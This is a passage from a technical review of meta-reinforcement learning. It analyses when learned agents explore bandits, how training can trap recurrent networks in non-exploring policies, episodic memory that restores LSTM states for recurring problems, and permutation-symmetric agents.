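$$n^* = \arg\max_n \Big[-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\,P(\hat\mu > 0 \mid \mu)\big]\Big].$$

Each exploratory pull earns −1 on average, which gives the first term. On the remaining $T-n$ pulls, the player earns $\mu$ per pull if the estimate $\hat\mu$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The estimate combines the prior with the average reward $\bar r$ from the $n$ pulls, each weighted by its precision:

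$$\hat\mu = \frac{-1/\sigma_p^2 + n\,\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + n/\sigma_l^2}.$$

The case without noise is a useful illustration. When $\sigma_l = 0$, one pull reveals $\mu$ exactly, so a second exploratory pull is never needed. The player then keeps the uncertain arm if $\mu$ is positive and otherwise takes 0 for the rest of the episode. Exploring therefore pays if

$$(T-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu, 0)] > 1.$$

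The left side is the average gain from knowing $\mu$, and the right side is the average cost of finding out.

| $\sigma_p$ | Chance that the uncertain arm is better | Average gain, $T = 10$ | Average gain, $T = 100$ | Shortest episode in which exploring pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.42 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 0.75 | 8.2 | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 31% | 3.6 | 39 | 4 pulls |

With 100 pulls and $\sigma_p = 0.5$, the gain of 0.42 from exploring is less than the loss of 1, so the best policy never explores. With $\sigma_p = 1$, the gain of 8.2 is much larger than the loss. For 100 pulls, exploring becomes worthwhile above $\sigma_p \approx 0.58$. With only ten pulls, the best policy never explores even at $\sigma_p = 1$, although the uncertain arm is better in about one episode in six.

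A fixed choice can be best when there is hardly anything to learn, or when there is something useful to learn but the episode is too short to make up for the reward lost while learning it. Lange and Sprekeler draw the same conclusion about animals, arguing that behaviours should evolve to be innate if they work everywhere or would take too long to learn.

Noise makes exploration take more pulls, because the player needs several to get a useful estimate. The next table uses the formula to give the average total for each number of exploratory pulls when $\sigma_p = 1$ and $T = 100$. The average total for never exploring is 0.

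| Exploratory pulls | $\sigma_l = 0$ | $\sigma_l = 1$ | $\sigma_l = 1.5$ | $\sigma_l = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 |

At $\sigma_l = 2$, never exploring does at least as well as any number of exploratory pulls, and by the formula this bandit falls on the non-learning side of the threshold.

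That verdict depends on the formula's assumption that the player fixes $n$ in advance. A player can do better by stopping early after a bad result. For example, at $\sigma_l = 2$ the player could pull the uncertain arm once and give up on it unless the reward is above 0.5. The reward is above 0.5 in about a quarter of episodes, and in those the player would pull the arm five more times before deciding. This policy earns about 0.9 more per episode than never exploring. Lange and Sprekeler call their solution Bayes-optimal, but it is only the best policy with a fixed number of exploratory pulls. The true optimum explores in some bandits where their formula gives a fixed choice.

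### Networks on both sides of the threshold

Lange and Sprekeler trained 48-unit LSTMs on a grid of 400 combinations of $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$, five times for each combination. They used the same inputs and outer algorithm as Wang's bandit experiments. To count exploratory pulls, they tested the networks on bandits in which the uncertain arm's mean was always −1, which made it the worse arm.

The networks fell into the two regimes the theory predicts. Some sampled the uncertain arm before leaving it, and others went straight to the arm that pays 0. Longer episodes moved the boundary between the regimes in the predicted direction, so that networks explored in noisier bandits. This is good evidence that training can produce either policy with the same architecture and training settings. The evidence for exactly where the boundary lies is weaker, because Lange and Sprekeler compare two coloured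 maps and give no measure of how well they match.

The training schedule may also have affected the result. The discount factor started at 0.4 and rose to 0.999, because starting with a high value often hindered learning. At 0.4, a reward five trials away counts for only 1% of its value. Even in the noise-free bandit with $\sigma_p = 1$, exploring improves the discounted score only once the discount factor exceeds about 0.92. The outer algorithm therefore favoured the safe arm everywhere at first, including in bandits where the final objective favours exploring. The bonus for varied choices, which started high and shrank throughout training, probably kept the networks trying the other arm. Lange and Sprekeler found this gradual reduction crucial.

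### Two outcomes from the same training

Near the threshold, the same training can produce either policy. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different seeds on a bandit close to the threshold, on the side where their theory favours learning. Some networks never pulled the uncertain arm. The rest explored, but their average number of exploratory pulls varied widely. When Lange and Sprekeler repeated this further from the threshold, on either side, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

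The column for $\sigma_l = 1.5$ in the table above shows how such a split can arise. Two or three exploratory pulls are slightly better than none, but a single pull is worse. If a network never explores, an outer algorithm that improves the policy in small steps tends to leave it there, because trying the uncertain arm just once would reduce its reward. A network that already explores two or three times would also lose reward by exploring less. Both policies are local optima, and the seed can determine which one training reaches.

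This kind of disagreement between seeds has little effect on reward. The two policies earn the same at the threshold by definition, and in the example they differ by only 0.2 over 100 pulls. The failed seeds on Harlow's picture task, by contrast, missed most of the available reward. But the split still makes it hard to describe "the" algorithm that a training distribution produces. An average over seeds could look like moderate exploration when no single network explores moderately, and Lange and Sprekeler warn against drawing conclusions from pooled networks.

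Lange and Sprekeler also plotted the networks' activations along a few main directions. In a network trained where learning is worthwhile, the activations settled into one of two regions, depending on which arm was better. In a network trained where learning isn't worthwhile, they settled into a single region. Lange and Sprekeler describe these regions as attractors, which are states that the activations move towards and then stay in.

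The network's behaviour almost guarantees the single region. A network that always pulls the safe arm receives a reward of 0 every time, whatever the other arm would have given. Its inputs are the same in both kinds of episode, so its activations can't differ between them. The plot therefore doesn't show whether the network has lost the ability to respond to rewards or never receives an informative one. Forcing it to pull the uncertain arm a few times and then letting it choose freely would separate these possibilities.

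### Different lifetimes in a grid world

To test whether episode length matters in the same way outside bandits, Lange and Sprekeler trained larger LSTMs, with 256 units, to search a six-by-six grid for hidden rewards. A small reward was in the same place in every episode. A medium reward could be in any of five places, and a large one in any of 11 further away. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to its starting corner and could collect the reward again.

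Networks trained on short episodes repeatedly went to the small reward. Those trained on longer episodes searched for the medium reward first, and with enough time they searched for the large one. Once a network had found the large reward, it took a shorter route back to it. Near the end of an episode, when it could no longer get there in time, it went to the nearby small reward instead. The same network could therefore learn a reward's location within an episode and still use a choice stored in its weights when there was no time to use what it had learned.

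Changing the episode length after training reduced performance. Lange and Sprekeler trained each agent on one episode length and tested it on others. The return per step fell as the difference between the training and test lengths grew. In one comparison, all agents were tested on 100-step episodes, and those trained on shorter episodes did progressively worse.

The noise-free bandit suggests that training on episodes that are too short loses more reward than training on episodes that are too long. With $\sigma_p = 1$, a player who has learned never to explore because episodes last ten pulls misses an average gain of 7.2 when given 100. A player who has learned to test the arm once because episodes last 100 pulls loses only 0.25 when given ten. Lange and Sprekeler raise a practical version of this problem in robotics, where training a controller to adapt quickly helps to avoid damage but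 may also make it explore too little to find the best policy.

### When exploring pays and training still avoids it

On Norman and Clune's safe-arm bandit, four of their five recurrent networks never explored, although exploring earned more than twice as much as the fixed choice. Norman and Clune found the same failure in two tasks with movement, and in one of these the reward lost by exploring can be calculated exactly.

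In this task, the agent moves through a dark nine-by-nine grid with eight hidden objects. It has ten attempts of nine steps each, and the objects come back in the same places on every attempt. Their values are spread evenly between −4 and 2. Only a third of them are positive, with an average value of 1, so the first visit to an object earns −1 on average. On each later attempt, a player who returns only to the good ones gains an average of 1/3 per object found. An object found on the first attempt is therefore worth

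$$-1 + 9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2.$$

This is the same calculation as for the noise-free bandit, with a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, but it assumes that the player always returns to good objects and avoids bad ones. If a half-trained agent collects only a fraction $q$ of that gain, exploring is worth $3q - 1$, which is negative when $q$ is below 1/3. Early in training, the outer algorithm therefore eliminates exploration, as it does on the safe-arm bandit. Once the agent stops exploring, it gets no more practice at returning to good objects, so $q$ doesn't improve.

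The recurrent networks rarely moved and earned an average total of 0.2. Norman and Clune made the task easier by raising the lowest value to about −2.8, so that a player needed to return just over once to make up for the loss from a visit, but the networks still earned only 0.4. When no object had a negative value, the networks moved around and earned reward. Longer training is unlikely to help, since the networks converged on standing still almost immediately.

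In the other movement task, a maze, the agent could see the reward locations but not whether they were good or bad. All five recurrent networks learned to turn on the spot and earned exactly 0 in every test, while ideal play would earn at most 0.64.

Norman and Clune propose training two policies to avoid the trap. One only exploits, and learns to get the most from a single attempt. The other only explores, and is rewarded when the exploiting policy then does better than on any earlier attempt. After training, they test how many exploratory attempts to make before switching to the exploiting policy. Because the exploring policy isn't penalized for visiting bad objects, training no longer discourages exploration when the exploiting policy is unskilled.

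This method earned 2.0 in the dark grid, 0.47 in the maze, and 127.7 on the safe-arm bandit, where Thompson sampling earned slightly less. However, it used transformers and a different outer algorithm, so comparing it with the recurrent networks does not isolate the benefit of splitting the policy. The better evidence for their explanation is still that the recurrent networks earned 117.9 on the bandit when the safe arm's reward was 0.

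Lange and Sprekeler's bandit also has a safe arm whose reward is higher than the alternative's average, but their networks did not get stuck like this away from the threshold. One likely reason is that their task has only one uncertain arm. A network has to remember whether that arm was good, while the networks on the safe-arm bandit had to find the best of nine arms and keep returning to it. The slowly shrinking bonus for varied choices may also have helped by giving the networks practice with the uncertain arm before they could use what they found.

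### Training without credit for later rewards

The accounts so far explain exploration by the later rewards it brings. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether training must credit actions for those later rewards. They expected exploration to need three things: problems that last long enough for information to be useful, a memory of earlier outcomes, and credit for later rewards. They removed each in turn.

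Their agent was a transformer, not a recurrent network. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions and rewards. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate and got no bonus for exploring. The outer algorithm, deep Q-learning, used data from uniformly random actions. This avoids the trap in the dark grid, because the training data included examples of every action even if the agent avoided exploring early in training.

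The main task was a three-armed bandit whose arms pay 1 or 0. After each pull, the program replaced the bandit with probability $1/n$, so each bandit lasted $n$ pulls on average. The scores below run from 0 for random play to 1 for a player who knows the best arm. They appear to come from agents trained with full memory and a discount of 0.9 per pull.

| Average pulls per bandit | Greedy with occasional random pulls | Thompson sampling | Transformer |
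|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when each problem is brief, but the scores aren't enough to show this. Thompson sampling explores by design, and its score falls just as steeply because any policy has less time to use what it learns. In the last row, each bandit lasts one pull, so every policy scores zero on average whether or not it explores.

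Removing memory had a clearer effect. With 30 pulls per bandit, the transformer scored 0.70 with a context of 1,024 tokens (the units in which it reads its record), 0.79 with 256, 0.57 with 128 and 0.55 with 64. With 32 tokens it fell to −0.05, or chance level. Good play therefore requires memory. But an agent that forgets its outcomes can't exploit them either, so this result doesn't isolate exploration any better than the previous one.

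Rentschler and Roberts set the discount between pulls to zero, so that an arm's value was only its expected immediate reward. Surprisingly, they report no appreciable loss of performance on the bandit, though they don't give the scores.

They suggest that the transformer approximates Thompson sampling because its value estimates vary seemingly at random with irrelevant details of its context, as if it were drawing a plausible payout for each arm. To support this, they plot how much the agent's choices varied between runs on the same bandit after different random contexts. The choices varied a lot at first and less as the agent gained experience. They also cite a workshop paper on random-looking outputs from transformers, but acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

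The plot only weakly supports this explanation. Rentschler and Roberts don't check whether the agent chooses each arm as often as Thompson sampling would. Many other policies also vary at first and settle down later. For example, an agent would do this if it broke ties between untried arms according to irrelevant details and otherwise followed its best estimates.

A simpler explanation is that the player always picks the arm with the highest expected payout on the next pull, with no random draws. If payout rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an untried arm has an expected payout of 1/2, and an arm that fails on its first pull drops to 1/3, so the player switches to an untried arm. The player explores only as a side effect of seeking the next reward, but can still earn a lot in short runs. In the five-armed comparison by Duan and colleagues, this greedy rule earned as much as Thompson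 sampling over 100 pulls.

Chen and colleagues show that high reward is not proof of exploration. On five-armed bandits with normally distributed rewards, a greedy rule averaged 0.91 per pull over the first 50 pulls, compared with 0.77 for Thompson sampling. Yet in 25% of episodes, the greedy rule never chose the best arm again between pull 50 and pull 300. This never happened with Thompson sampling, and by pull 300 its average reward was nearly as high as the greedy rule's. An agent that beats Thompson sampling on runs of about 30 pulls may therefore be exploring less, so the missing scores matter less than a record of how often the agent abandons the best arm.

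Credit for later rewards did matter in a second task, where the agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. When Rentschler and Roberts kept the credit for later steps within an attempt but removed it between attempts, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41. They suggest that the agent estimates the distribution of rewards less accurately when rewards are many steps away. The result also fits the simpler explanation, since finding a new route takes a sequence of moves, and the agent cannot tell from one disappointing outcome which sequence is right.

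Wang's 11-armed task would be a better test of what the agent can do without being credited for rewards from later pulls. An agent that accurately estimated only the next reward would never choose the informative arm. Accidental exploration can find a good arm among promising ones, but it gives the agent no reason to pull an arm that is known to give less reward.

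## Bandits that come back: remembering solved problems

A network trained in the standard way must explore a problem again each time it returns, and it loses reward while exploring. This happens because the program resets the activations at the start of every episode, which erases whatever the network had learned about the problem. The forgetting did no harm in the earlier bandit experiments, because each episode brought a newly drawn bandit and nothing marked a repeat. It matters when problems recur and the network could recognise them.

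In *Been There, Done That*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) designed bandits of this kind and gave the LSTM a long-term memory for them. Their basic task has ten arms and episodes of ten trials. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other nine do so with probability 0.1. A player who remembers the best arm from last time averages a reward of 9 per episode. A player who starts afresh has to search. Even if one pull were enough to tell whether an arm is good, the search would take 4.5 wrong pulls on average. Each wrong pull lowers the expected reward by 0.8, so this player's average regret is at least 3.6 and average reward at most 5.4.

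### Cues whose meaning keeps changing

Meta-RL experiments usually draw each problem independently of earlier ones. Ritter and colleagues describe sequences in which earlier problems can come back. In one scheme, after $n$ problems the program creates a new one with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$ and otherwise repeats an earlier one, favouring those that have come up often. With $\alpha = 5$, the chance of a new problem falls from 50% for the sixth problem to about 5% for the 101st.

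For the bandits they used a simpler scheme that repeats every problem equally often:

1. The program picks ten barcodes, each a string of ten binary digits, and pairs each one with a different best arm.
2. It puts ten copies of each pair into a bag and draws them out in random order, which gives 100 episodes. The barcode identifies the bandit in each episode.
3. After these 100 episodes, which Ritter and colleagues call an epoch, it empties the long-term memory and makes new pairs.

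The third step stops the network from storing the answers in its weights. A barcode that goes with arm 3 in one epoch may go with arm 7 in the next, so the network has to learn which arm each barcode goes with from its pulls in the current epoch.

### Putting an old state back

At the end of each episode, the system saves the LSTM's cell state together with the cue. On every step of a later episode it finds the saved cue closest to the current one and retrieves the cell state stored with it, $c_{\text{ep}}$. The LSTM's update rule gains a third term:

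$$c_t = i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t + f_t \circ c_{t-1} + r_t \circ c_{\text{ep}}, \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_{xr}x_t + W_{hr}h_{t-1} + b_r).$$

The first two terms are those of an ordinary LSTM. The network computes the new gate $r_t$ like the other gates, from the current input $x_t$ and previous output $h_{t-1}$, and the outer algorithm trains the gate's weights along with the rest. The previous cell state is zero when an episode begins, so an open gate roughly restores the state the network was in when it last finished with this bandit.

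Adding the old state works because the network can already use it, since the same weights produced that state and turned it into choices. When Ritter and colleagues instead fed the 50 retrieved numbers to the LSTM as extra inputs, performance fell to chance. They attribute this to noise from the many added inputs, which makes it hard for the network to learn to use the last action and reward. Compressing the 50 numbers to fewer than five made this version work on some of the tasks.

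A nearest-neighbour search returns a stored state even when the current barcode is new, and that state belongs to a different bandit. Ritter and colleagues don't explain how the trained network handles this. It could try the recalled arm first and search if that arm fails. This would waste about one pull in each of the ten episodes per epoch that introduce a new barcode, and the recalled arm would be right in the other 90.

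The search also returns only one state at a time, so the system has no direct way to combine its memories. A player who could consult all the stored states would find new bandits easier as the epoch went on, because no two barcodes share a best arm. By the time the tenth barcode appeared, only one arm would be left as a candidate for the best.

### Three situations that call for different kinds of learning

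The memory system earned far more reward on the barcode bandits than either an ordinary LSTM or an LSTM that received the barcode as an extra input. Ritter and colleagues tuned the training settings for the ordinary LSTM, so the tuning didn't favour their own design. The LSTM with the barcode input is the more useful comparison because it saw the barcode but had nowhere to store what the barcode meant. The reset erased what it learned in each episode, and the new pairings made anything stored in its weights outdated.

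| Situation | Where the answer can come from | Ordinary LSTM | LSTM that also sees the cue | LSTM with stored states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful cue | Trying the arms | Searches | Searches | Searches |
| Cue with one meaning throughout training | The weights | Searches, because it doesn't see the cue | Could choose correctly at once (not tested) | Could recall the arm after one meeting (not tested) |
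| Cue with a new meaning in each epoch | An earlier episode with the same cue | Searches every time | Searches every time | Searches at first, then recalls |

Ritter and colleagues didn't test the condition in the middle row, where the cue identifies the good arm, just as the lamp above it does, so there is nothing to learn within an episode.

The barcode experiment shows that some memory has to survive the reset, but not that this memory must be saved cell states, because neither baseline had any lasting memory. An LSTM whose activations carried over through the whole epoch would be a stronger baseline, though it would have to remember ten barcodes and their arms over 1,000 trials.

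Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Control as Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to this comparison. In their task, a choice leads to one of two states, and a cue can refer back to an earlier trial. Reaching the same state as on that trial gives exactly the same reward. The cue appears at least 25 trials after the original event. The control was the same network with its new gate held at zero, so it could still carry information from trial to trial in its activations. It earned significantly less on the cued trials than the network with a working gate. So on this task, an ordinary LSTM did not learn to store dozens of cues in its activations, although nothing in principle ruled that out.

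### Characters that never look quite the same

A barcode returns in exactly the same form, so recognizing it is trivial. For a second set of ten-armed bandits, Ritter and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and showed a different drawing each time a character returned. Recognition was still fairly easy, because a separate network, pretrained on such characters, converted each drawing into 128 numbers. The LSTM that received the cue as an input failed on this task because 128 numbers were too many for it.

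Ritter and colleagues then froze the weights and plotted regret separately for each character's first appearance, second appearance and so on. At the first appearance, the memory system's regret was similar to that of the Gittins index, UCB and Thompson sampling. Its regret was significantly lower at the second and kept falling after that. The ordinary LSTM performed about as well as the three hand-designed algorithms and did not improve when characters reappeared.

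As Ritter and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with the hand-designed algorithms favors the system from the second meeting with a bandit onward, because those algorithms start each episode with no information from earlier ones. A Thompson sampler that kept a separate tally for each character would also improve between meetings. The drop in the system's own regret between meetings, while its weights were frozen, is better evidence that it remembers.

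Ritter and colleagues also conclude that the system can save an unfinished search and resume it later. Searches do often end unfinished, since the best arm fails on one pull in ten and ten pulls are often too few to find it. But regret would keep falling even if the system remembered only its successes and restarted every failed search, because it gets another chance to find the best arm each time a bandit returns. To separate these explanations, one could look only at bandits still unsolved after the first encounter and count how often the system retries arms that have already failed.

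### Recombined arms and a small maze

In a third bandit task, the cues belong to single arms instead of whole bandits. Each episode presents two stimuli, one rewarded with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, which swap positions at random from trial to trial. An epoch has 400 stimuli, each appearing in five episodes, usually with a different partner. The task resembles Harlow's, except that the objects reappear in later episodes. The network has to associate each stimulus with its role, as it did with the pictures, but now it also has to remember that association across episodes.

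The retrieved state is partly out of date here. It includes the stimulus previously paired with the familiar one, which is probably absent now, and it may place the familiar stimulus on the wrong side. The system's regret still fell as it saw stimuli repeatedly, even though its weights were frozen. It helps that one stimulus in each pair is always good and the other bad, so remembering either one is enough to choose correctly.

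Memory can reduce regret by less in this task, though, because even without memory of earlier episodes, ideal play on two arms linked in this way has a regret of only about 0.6, compared with at least 3.6 on the ten-armed bandits.

The strongest result comes from a task without bandit arms, in which a barcode indicates where the goal lies in a four-by-four maze. The system earned more on average than any player could without remembering earlier episodes, so poor training of the competing networks can't explain the result.

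### What the gate restores

Ritter and colleagues intended the gate to admit a memory only when it is useful. In a version of the task with cues that refer to earlier trials, the gate opened more once cues became available. Its average value was 0.365 before correct choices and 0.358 before wrong ones. This difference is statistically reliable but tiny, and the researchers suggest that other processes may also control how the network uses its memories.

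*The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger, 2021) examined the same gate in a simplified Harlow task with symbols instead of photographs. Each combination of an object pair and its rewarded object has its own context vector, which serves as the key to the memory. The network was trained on 80 objects and tested on 20 others. When a combination returned during the test, the network chose correctly from the first trial, where a player without memory can only guess. This result comes from the best 30 of 50 training runs.

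The test shows that the method works for objects absent from training. It doesn't show that the network recognised a pair by sight, because the system looks up the context vector, not the objects.

By the end of training, the gate had settled at nearly the same values in every episode. About a quarter of its entries were almost fully open, and about 30% were almost closed. It therefore acted mainly as a fixed filter that selected which parts of the old state to restore. A fixed filter is enough in this version because the memory returns a vector of zeros for a new combination, so the gate has nothing to block.

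When AlKhamissi and colleagues then silenced the units with the most open gates, first-trial performance on returning combinations fell by about 30%. Silencing units with more closed gates mostly made the network slower to find the fixation cross. Silencing units provides better evidence than a correlation between activity and behaviour, such as the one Wang and colleagues reported for volatility, because it shows that the choice depends on the restored units.

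### Deciding what to store and what to look up

In all these experiments, the programmer decided when to save a state and which cue to save it under. Ritter and colleagues list both as limitations, since real tasks rarely have clear endings or cues that arrive in a separate channel.

Learning when to store a memory is difficult because storing brings no immediate reward. If a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay, storing a memory that proves useful 50 steps later gets only 0.5% of the credit. Lu, Norman and Shohamy (2024), in *A Normative Account of the Influence of Contextual Familiarity and Novelty*, avoided this problem by giving credit directly to the moment of storage whenever the retrieved memory led to a reward. Without that change, their networks hardly ever stored anything.

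The task offers a choice between two items, and an old item keeps its earlier value of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A new item is worth 0.5 on average, so a player who remembers the old item's value and takes that item only when it is worth more than 0.5 earns 0.65 on average, compared with 0.5 without memory. The networks learned to store new items, retrieve old ones and choose accordingly.

The networks' use of memory also depended on the training distribution, in which a familiar background picture always came before a familiar item. When Lu and colleagues broke this link in a test with frozen weights, the networks still relied more on memory after a familiar picture.

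Zheng, Wolf and colleagues (2025) studied the choice of cue in *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization*. Their agent explores small mazes, each marked by a vector, and later returns to one of the last five. In the harder version, the vector has changed when the agent returns, but by the same transformation in every maze. The agent can therefore store the transformation in its weights, but it has to store each goal's location with its memory of that particular maze. Agents that learned how to form and look up their cues reached the goal in fewer steps than agents that matched the raw observations.

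When Zheng and colleagues added a second goal with its own transformation, the order of practice affected what the agent learned. It learned to look up memories for only one goal when they mixed practice on the two, but for both when they grouped practice by goal.

However, in the simplest version, where the vectors matched, agents with a usable memory were slower in new mazes than agents without one. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to interference from old memories when none of them is relevant.

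### Longer histories and stored weights

A transformer can keep earlier episodes in its context instead of a separate store, but only while the episodes fit. Rentschler and Roberts took this approach in a grid task where each map lasted 30 attempts on average. Cutting the context from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.12, not far above random play. Their agent also never had to recognise an old map, because the task did not deliberately bring old maps back.

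*Neural Subspace Reallocation* (2026) stores solutions as small sets of additional weights and reloads them when a task returns. On a repeating cycle of five tasks, the system took an average of 1.3 training batches to regain 97% of its original accuracy, compared with 13.3 without the store. On a cycle of three tasks, the full system needed 3.3 batches and a simple method that took turns in a fixed order needed 4.1, a difference well within the variation between the three seeds. The system still has to train after each return, whereas Ritter's network resumes a solved bandit with its weights frozen.

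## Tests with relabelled arms, new inputs and new kinds of task

In every test so far, the network's inputs and outputs kept the meanings they had in training. Some tests drew payouts from another distribution or swapped them partway through an episode, but a network trained on two arms always played two arms. UCB, a hand-written rule, applies the same formula to each arm's average payout and pull count, so it can play any number of arms, and renumbering them doesn't affect how well it plays.

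### Separate weights for every arm

A plain recurrent network computes each new activation or output $b$ as

$$h_b \leftarrow \tanh\Big(\sum_a x_a\, v_{ab}\Big).$$

Here $x_a$ runs over everything the network receives, including its own previous activations, its last action and the last reward, and $v_{ab}$ is a separate weight for each pair of $a$ and $b$. An LSTM has more such weights, but they are also separate for each pair. In a 48-unit LSTM with one input per arm for the last action, arms 1 and 2 each have their own 192 input weights and 48 output weights, and nothing links the two sets. The outer algorithm therefore has to train the response to a win separately for each arm, and the network has no weights for arm 3.

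UCB's indifference to numbering is an example of permutation symmetry. If $\rho$ is any renumbering of the arms, a symmetric policy satisfies

$$P\big(\text{choose } \rho(a) \mid \rho(\text{history})\big) = P\big(\text{choose } a \mid \text{history}\big).$$

An ordinary network can come close to this if it is trained on suitable problems. In Wang's two-armed bandits, each arm was equally likely to be the better one, so favouring an arm by its number did not raise the average reward. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) argue in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* that if the first arm is much better than the second throughout training, the network should learn to pull it whatever the rewards, and so fail when the second arm is better.

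They didn't run this as an experiment, but the regret can be calculated. If arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.9 and arm 2 with probability 0.1 in every training episode, always pulling arm 1 gives zero regret. If the arms' numbers are then swapped in the test, always pulling arm 1 gives a regret of 80 over 100 pulls. A symmetric network can't learn to always pull arm 1, because it has no way to prefer an arm by its number. For this network, the problem is the same as Wang's easy linked task, where ideal play has a regret of about 0.6. With ideal play, its regret would therefore be about 0.6 per episode both in training and after the swap.

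Symmetry helps when the arms' labels are arbitrary but lowers reward when they carry information. In Wang's 11-armed task, the eleventh arm's payout gives the number of the best arm, and a player who knows this averages 20.55 over five trials. A symmetric player can't tell which arm is the eleventh, or which arm a payout of 0.3 refers to, so it can only search the arms without repeats, which averages about 10.3.

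### Building a network from identical parts

Standard neural-network training is already symmetric in this sense. Backpropagation, the usual method, changes the weight between input $a$ and output $b$ by

$$\Delta w_{ab} = -\alpha\, x_a\, \delta_b,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $x_a$ is the input's activity and $\delta_b$ is the error at the output. Every weight follows the same rule, so the rule works for a layer of any size, and with random starting weights the order of the inputs and outputs doesn't matter. Training a recurrent network by backpropagation doesn't pass this symmetry on to the learned algorithm, which runs in the activations and depends on each separate $v_{ab}$.

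Kirsch and colleagues therefore built a recurrent network, SymLA (symmetric learning agents), whose activations follow one shared rule. It works as follows.

1. Start with a single layer that connects every input to every output, and replace each weight with a small LSTM. The LSTM between input $a$ and output $b$ has its own state $h_{ab}$, but all the LSTMs have the same weights $\theta$.
2. On each step, this LSTM receives the current value of input $a$, a signal for whether the agent's last action was $b$, and the last reward.
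3. It also receives two messages. One combines the states of all the LSTMs that lead to output $b$, and the other combines the states of all the LSTMs that start at input $a$.
4. Each LSTM updates its state. A shared function turns the new states into messages, which the network adds up along each row and column of the layer.
5. The network repeats the update once more. One number in each output's message then sets how likely the agent is to choose that action.

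The sums in step 4 let the LSTMs exchange information about different arms without using the arms' numbers, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Adding an arm requires more copies of the same LSTM but no new weights to train. A balancing task with four inputs and two actions needs eight copies.

As in the ordinary network, the weights stay frozen during a test and all learning happens in the states. But here $\theta$ can't contain an instruction that applies only to arm 1. It can still contain rules about how arms relate to each other. The rule "a win on one arm is evidence against the other" is unchanged when the arms swap numbers, so a symmetric network can learn to use the link between arms.

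Kirsch and colleagues also used a different outer algorithm from Wang's. Their method, evolution strategies, tries out many slightly altered versions of $\theta$ and moves $\theta$ towards those that earned more reward. This avoids storing every step of a long episode for backpropagation, but it needs many more episodes. Training a bandit network took 4,000 updates, each of which tested 512 altered versions for 100 episodes apiece. That is about 200 million episodes, compared with 20,000 in Wang's experiments.

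### Bandits with two arms and with more

Kirsch and colleagues first repeated Wang's two-armed experiments. They trained ordinary and symmetric networks on each of the five distributions, four with linked arms and one with independent arms, and tested every network on all five. The symmetric network's regret was similar to the ordinary network's. They had expected this because both arms have the same payout distribution in all five settings, so a network loses no useful information by ignoring how the arms are numbered.

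The ordinary networks also reproduced the average performance that Wang and colleagues had reported, although Kirsch and colleagues averaged three training runs instead of picking the best five of 100. Wang's results on these tasks therefore probably don't depend on selecting the best runs, at least with this outer algorithm, which uses much more computation.

They then changed the number of arms between training and test, which is impossible with an ordinary network. Each arm's payout probability was drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the symmetric network's regret over 100 pulls. The last column gives the regret from choosing at random, calculated from that distribution.

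| Tested on | Trained on 8 arms | Trained on 10 arms | Trained on 12 arms | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms | 12 | 14 | 20 | 16.7 |
| 8 arms | 13 | 13 | 15 | 38.9 |
| 10 arms | 15 | 15 | 16 | 40.9 |
| 12 arms | 17 | 17 | 17 | 42.3 |

The learned algorithm transfers almost perfectly between 8 and 12 arms. A network trained only on 8 arms does as well on 12 as a network trained on 12.

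Transfer to two arms is much worse. On two-armed problems, a network trained on two arms had a regret of 4.2, while the network trained on 12 did no better than random choice. Transfer from two arms to larger numbers also failed. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that two arms allow a more specialised solution, which doesn't work for larger numbers. For example, after a disappointing result on one of two arms, the player has only one other arm to try, while with eight arms it still has to choose among seven. The architecture lets a network play any number of arms, but whether it plays them well still depends on the problems it was trained on.

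The symmetric network's regret on many arms is also fairly high, even without transfer. Duan's ordinary recurrent network earned 84.9 with 50 arms and 100 pulls, where the best arm would earn 98.0 on average, so its regret was about 13. The symmetric network has a regret of about 13 with only eight arms, which is an easier problem. Its architecture may be the reason, but Duan's network also had a different size and outer algorithm. Kirsch and colleagues didn't train an ordinary network on eight or more arms, so their experiments can't separate these causes.

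### Shuffled controls and swapped rewards

Kirsch and colleagues tested relabelling itself on small physics-based control tasks rather than bandits. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it swings up a jointed arm, and in MountainCar, it drives a weak car out of a valley. The researchers trained networks on each task with its inputs and actions in their usual order, then shuffled both in the test.

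With the inputs and outputs in their usual order, the ordinary and symmetric networks performed similarly. After they were shuffled, the symmetric network did as well as before and the ordinary one failed. Training had not prepared the ordinary network for the shuffle, because in every training episode the same input gave the pole's angle and the same output pushed the cart left.

The symmetric network succeeds in this test because of its design. It can't distinguish inputs or actions by their position, so shuffling them leaves its task the same and can't change its average score. The score before the shuffle is the informative result. It shows that a network can learn to control these systems even though it has to work out which input is which and what each action does in every new lifetime (its whole run on one problem, which may span several episodes).

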